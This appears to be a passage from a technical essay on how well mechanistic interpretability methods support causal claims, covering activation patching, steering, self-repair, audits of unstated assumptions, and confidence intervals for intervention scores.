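Othello-GPT only predicts moves, so it can't provide evidence of general use. The mosaic patches come closer, because one patched state produced consistent answers to several questions about a family. Shih and colleagues followed their flipped bit beyond the next step. In one version of the task, the model's later steps agreed with the flipped bit about 86% of the time at each of the next three states. They agreed less reliably in the other version, and both versions involved only one kind of task.

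### Average effects and single cases

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that papers often claim more than their experiments support. They use Pearl's three levels of causal question, with a model that refuses harmful requests as the example:

1. Association: do certain activations predict refusal?
2. Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
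3. Counterfactual: on a particular prompt where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level does not settle a question at the next. Patching is evidence at the second level. If S is the patched part of the network, a successful experiment shows that, over a set of prompts,

average P(output | do(S = new value), prompt) ≠ average P(output | prompt).

Calling S "the refusal mechanism" implies that the model could not have refused without S and that no other part would have done the same job, but the experiment tested neither claim.

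In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording suggested a higher level than the method supported. Typically, a paper described a patching result with "encodes" or "the circuit". Language models coded the claims and people checked some of the coding, but seven models agreed only moderately. The coding rules also put "encodes" at the counterfactual level regardless of what the authors meant. When the team stopped counting claims that exceeded the evidence only through conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. They say the figure measures how readers could interpret the wording and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

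They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A doctor can't observe how a treated patient would have done without the drug, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a patch. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same result, so comparing the two runs is enough to verify a counterfactual claim about that patch on that prompt.

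They don't answer the question about the high-level variable, which other vectors could also have set, or about prompts that nobody has tried.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

Even a claim about average effects depends on assumptions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for patching: the patched parts include every route by which the information affects the output, the patch activates no dormant route, and the measured output captures the behaviour in question. Papers often report a high score on a metric such as interchange-intervention accuracy without stating the assumptions needed for that score to support the causal claim.

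Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods. None had a section stating its assumptions, though six discussed them partially. The other four didn't discuss them at all. Five papers treated a score as causal support without separately stating the assumptions, and three did so with caveats. The remaining two, both studies of how such scores can mislead, kept the score separate from the assumptions.

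A second audit had two coders assess 30 papers, but they saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They again found no dedicated section, which is almost no evidence about the main texts. The first audit's count of zero in ten is better evidence because that audit searched the main texts, although it had only one coder. In the second audit, between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for a statement of assumptions, depending on how the audit resolved disagreements. The two coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper had partially disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's κ was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

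Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test each assumption or say what would count against it, and explain what changes if the assumption fails. For the edit to E6, one entry could be: "We assume that the edit does not work through a hidden pathway. If clamping the later layers removes the effect, we will claim control but not use."

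### When patching one layer does nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid of text characters toward a goal. A nonlinear probe identified the contents of squares with 70 to 76% accuracy from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. A linear probe was only 39% accurate on grids where the nonlinear probe did best.

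To test whether the model used this information, the team made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was optimal in both grids of a pair, and the model chose an optimal move in each. The team then copied activations from one run to the other at layer 7, 15 or 23. They tried four sets of tokens: the whole grid, only the changed squares, those just before the written reasoning, and those just after it.

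Patching a single layer did not change the predicted action in any of the 456 runs. Patching all the layers at once always changed it, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the action. In a control where the best move was the same in both grids, the predicted action stayed the same in all 144 runs.

Too few runs can't explain the null result. If the runs were independent, zero changes in 456 would put the true rate below about 3/456, or 0.7%, with 95% confidence. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is distributed across layers, but other explanations also fit:

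- Later tokens may have fetched the information from the grid before the patched layer.
- The written reasoning may have named the old move, so the model could read it there.
- The measure may have been too coarse. The team recorded only whether the predicted action changed, and they note elsewhere that its probability approaches 1 after the reasoning. A patch could lower the action's score considerably and still leave it in first place.

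The successful all-layer patches don't show which of these explanations is right. Patching every layer at the token just before the action includes the last layer, which the network converts directly into its output, so the patch simply copies the source's answer. Patching every layer at the grid tokens gives later tokens what they would have received from the other grid, so it is close to an environment edit.

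The experiment therefore shows that none of these single-layer patches was enough to change the action, but the model may still use its map of the grid. Patching blocks of neighbouring layers and recording the scores of all four moves would help narrow down the explanation.

### Redundancy and self-repair

A network can also have more than one way of producing the same output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, a later one seemed to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this self-repair, though imperfect, in models of different families and sizes.

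*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John. Three attention heads help to write the correct name to the output. The correct name's lead over the other name starts at 2.57, and removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group alone.

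Before anyone removes the main heads, a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part. Suppose a toy network outputs the larger of p and b, and both are 1. Setting b to 0 leaves the output at 1, and so does removing n, which isn't connected to the output at all. But once p is 0, setting b to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still does nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore rank parts by

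growth = size of effect with the main parts removed − size of effect with them intact.

This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed. Freezing the selected heads at their normal outputs after removing the main ones sharply reduced the correct name's lead, which is good evidence that their response compensated for the removal. The method requires the researcher to know the main parts already.

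Some of this apparent repair may be a side effect of how the intact network works. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each one, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The team varied the core's signal on a scale λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at −1 it has the value for the opposite version of the statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. Within that range, the contribution of a later component was roughly

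contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" does not depend on the core, and γ measures how the component responds to it. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and it was negative in 52 of them. These 52 pull against the core's signal, so weakening the core also weakens their pull.

For example, suppose the core contributes 4λ and a later neuron contributes 0.5 − 1.5λ. Normally λ is 1, and the total is 4 − 1 = 3. Removing the core's signal sets λ to 0, and the total becomes 0.5. The output falls by only 2.5, although the core was contributing 4, because the later neuron's contribution rises by 1.5. That neuron follows the same formula in both cases, so no backup component has switched on to replace the core.

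Ahmad and colleagues think this explains self-repair in general. That seems premature, because they chose the 81 components for their links to words for truth and falsehood, and three of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2's name task didn't fit the pattern.

Their scale also shows a problem with setting activations to zero. If a neuron's activation is 6 for the true version of a statement and 2 for the false one, setting it to 0 on the true version corresponds to λ = −2, which is a stronger signal of falsehood than the false version produces. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, would remove the signal.

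For Othello-GPT, a small or absent effect at one site is weak evidence that the network doesn't use information about E6. The researcher can edit every known copy of that information, and can also hold later components at their normal values, to see whether a larger effect appears.

### When an interpretation works on some inputs

A score of 78% could mean that an interpretation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

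1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find activations that seem to encode the variable.
3. Patch between many pairs of inputs, in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs behave as predicted.
4. Train a classifier to recognise new inputs that belong to the group.

The last step matters because picking out successful pairs raises the score even if the successes were luck.

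In their simplest test, the team trained GPT-2 Small to compute y = (a and b) or c. Patching one location as if it encoded y scored about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups depending on whether "a and b" was true, as they should if the location encodes only c.

When "a and b" is false in both runs, y equals c and the patch works. When "a and b" is true in both, y is true whatever the patch does. When the runs differ, the prediction is right only if c is true in the source. If a, b and c are independent and each is true half the time, the runs match on "a and b" in 5/8 of pairs, and the expected score is

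5/8 × 100% + 3/8 × 50% = 81%,

which is close to the observed 78%. The partial failure thus pointed to a missing variable, "a and b". The team found it elsewhere in the network and repeated the procedure until they had recovered the whole formula.

The team also gave the language model Gemma 2 ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position. This held mainly for the first three statements and the last one. When they used this rule to choose new inputs, the score was 90%, and a classifier using the model's internal features raised it to 98%. The results therefore support the hypothesis only for statements near the ends of the list.

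A high score within a group supports the interpretation only if the group contains pairs with different values of the variable. In another test, a patch meant to carry a city's language scored 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. The source and target cities within each of these groups share a language, so a patch that did nothing would score almost as well.

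### How certain the score is

Researchers often check a score as the results come in and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. If n scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes n in advance, a simple interval is

average ± √(log(2/δ) / 2n),

with δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. To allow for stopping at any time, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These values add up to δ over all possible n, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong stays below δ. After 1,000 runs, the margin is 9.5 percentage points instead of 4.3. A more elaborate version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in the experiments. With it, 102 runs were enough to certify that restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small recovers at least 90% of its preference for the correct name on average, and 357 runs were enough for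 95%.

The method also lets a researcher test more of the edits that seem likely to fail. Suppose one kind of edit makes up 10% of the interventions that the claim covers, but the researcher makes it 40% of the sample. If half of these edits fail and no others do, the raw failure rate is 20%. Weighting each failure by 0.1/0.4 gives the correct rate of 5%.

How often a simplified network agrees with the original depends on which interventions the claim covers. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Under interventions that swapped each unit between two runs with a probability of 0.1, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At a probability of 0.5, agreement fell to 68.9%.

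Asiaee states that the method addresses the precision of an estimate, not whether the interpretation captures the real causal structure. A patch that works through a hidden pathway could still have a very narrow interval. A smaller problem is that the recovery score counts negative values as 0, which can hide patches that make things worse.

### When the methods disagree

In the table below, a method "works" if the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

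| Patching | Steering | Environment edit | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | works | The network responds to the change, but the researcher hasn't found the state responsible | Patch more layers and tokens, then narrow them down |
| fails | works | works | The vector controls the output, perhaps by an unusual route | Steer at natural strength and check how later steps use the edit |
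| works | fails | works | The network uses the state, but the vector or its strength is wrong | Build vectors from matched pairs and try several strengths |
| works | works | fails | The network can use the state, but this edit didn't change it | Probe the state after the edit |
| works | fails | fails | The patch carries something else or activates a dormant route | Match the source more closely and clamp the later layers |
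| fails | works | fails | The vector controls the output, with little evidence of use | Compare it with other vectors of the same length |

In the grid world, single-layer patches failed where an environment edit worked. The model chose a different move when the grid changed, so it must have processed the change somewhere. That alone doesn't show that it used a map, since a surface cue could have the same effect.

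Steering sometimes works where patching fails. Shih and colleagues found this in two models, using steering vectors far longer than the natural difference between states. When they subtracted the vector at a later layer, the task-specific effect disappeared unless that layer was late in the network, so there was no sign that the added vector had become a lasting representation of the task. In their state-tracking task, they already knew which directions held the bit being tracked. Steering produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for editing those directions, but only about 6 to 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay along them. Similar success rates can therefore come from quite different edits.

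A failed single-layer patch may be stronger evidence against a hypothesis in some models than in others. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports higher average recovery from patching in Llama models (0.275 to 0.295) than in an instruction-tuned Gemma model (0.101), although steering worked better in that Gemma model. It suggests the effect is concentrated in particular layers in Llama and spread over many in Gemma. It also describes steering that works even though the "logit lens", which converts an intermediate state directly into scores for the next token, doesn't show the answer. The lens can miss information that later layers still have to process, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

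If patching works but steering doesn't, the steering vector is the first thing to suspect. For example, an averaged vector would fail with the old "black" and "white" labels, but a patch from a game with the same player to move could still work.

An environment edit may fail because the model misread the new input, as happened with the models that couldn't see which way a chair was facing. If a probe shows that the state changed, another copy or route is probably overriding it.

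The most suspicious pattern is a patch that changes the output when the corresponding edit to the text does not. Suppose the source is the target's own text with one fact changed, and both runs give the same answer. If a patch between them produces a different answer, it has created a combination present in neither run. A dormant route could easily cause this.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods share a component. If a researcher patches and steers along the same learned direction, a fault in that direction affects both results.
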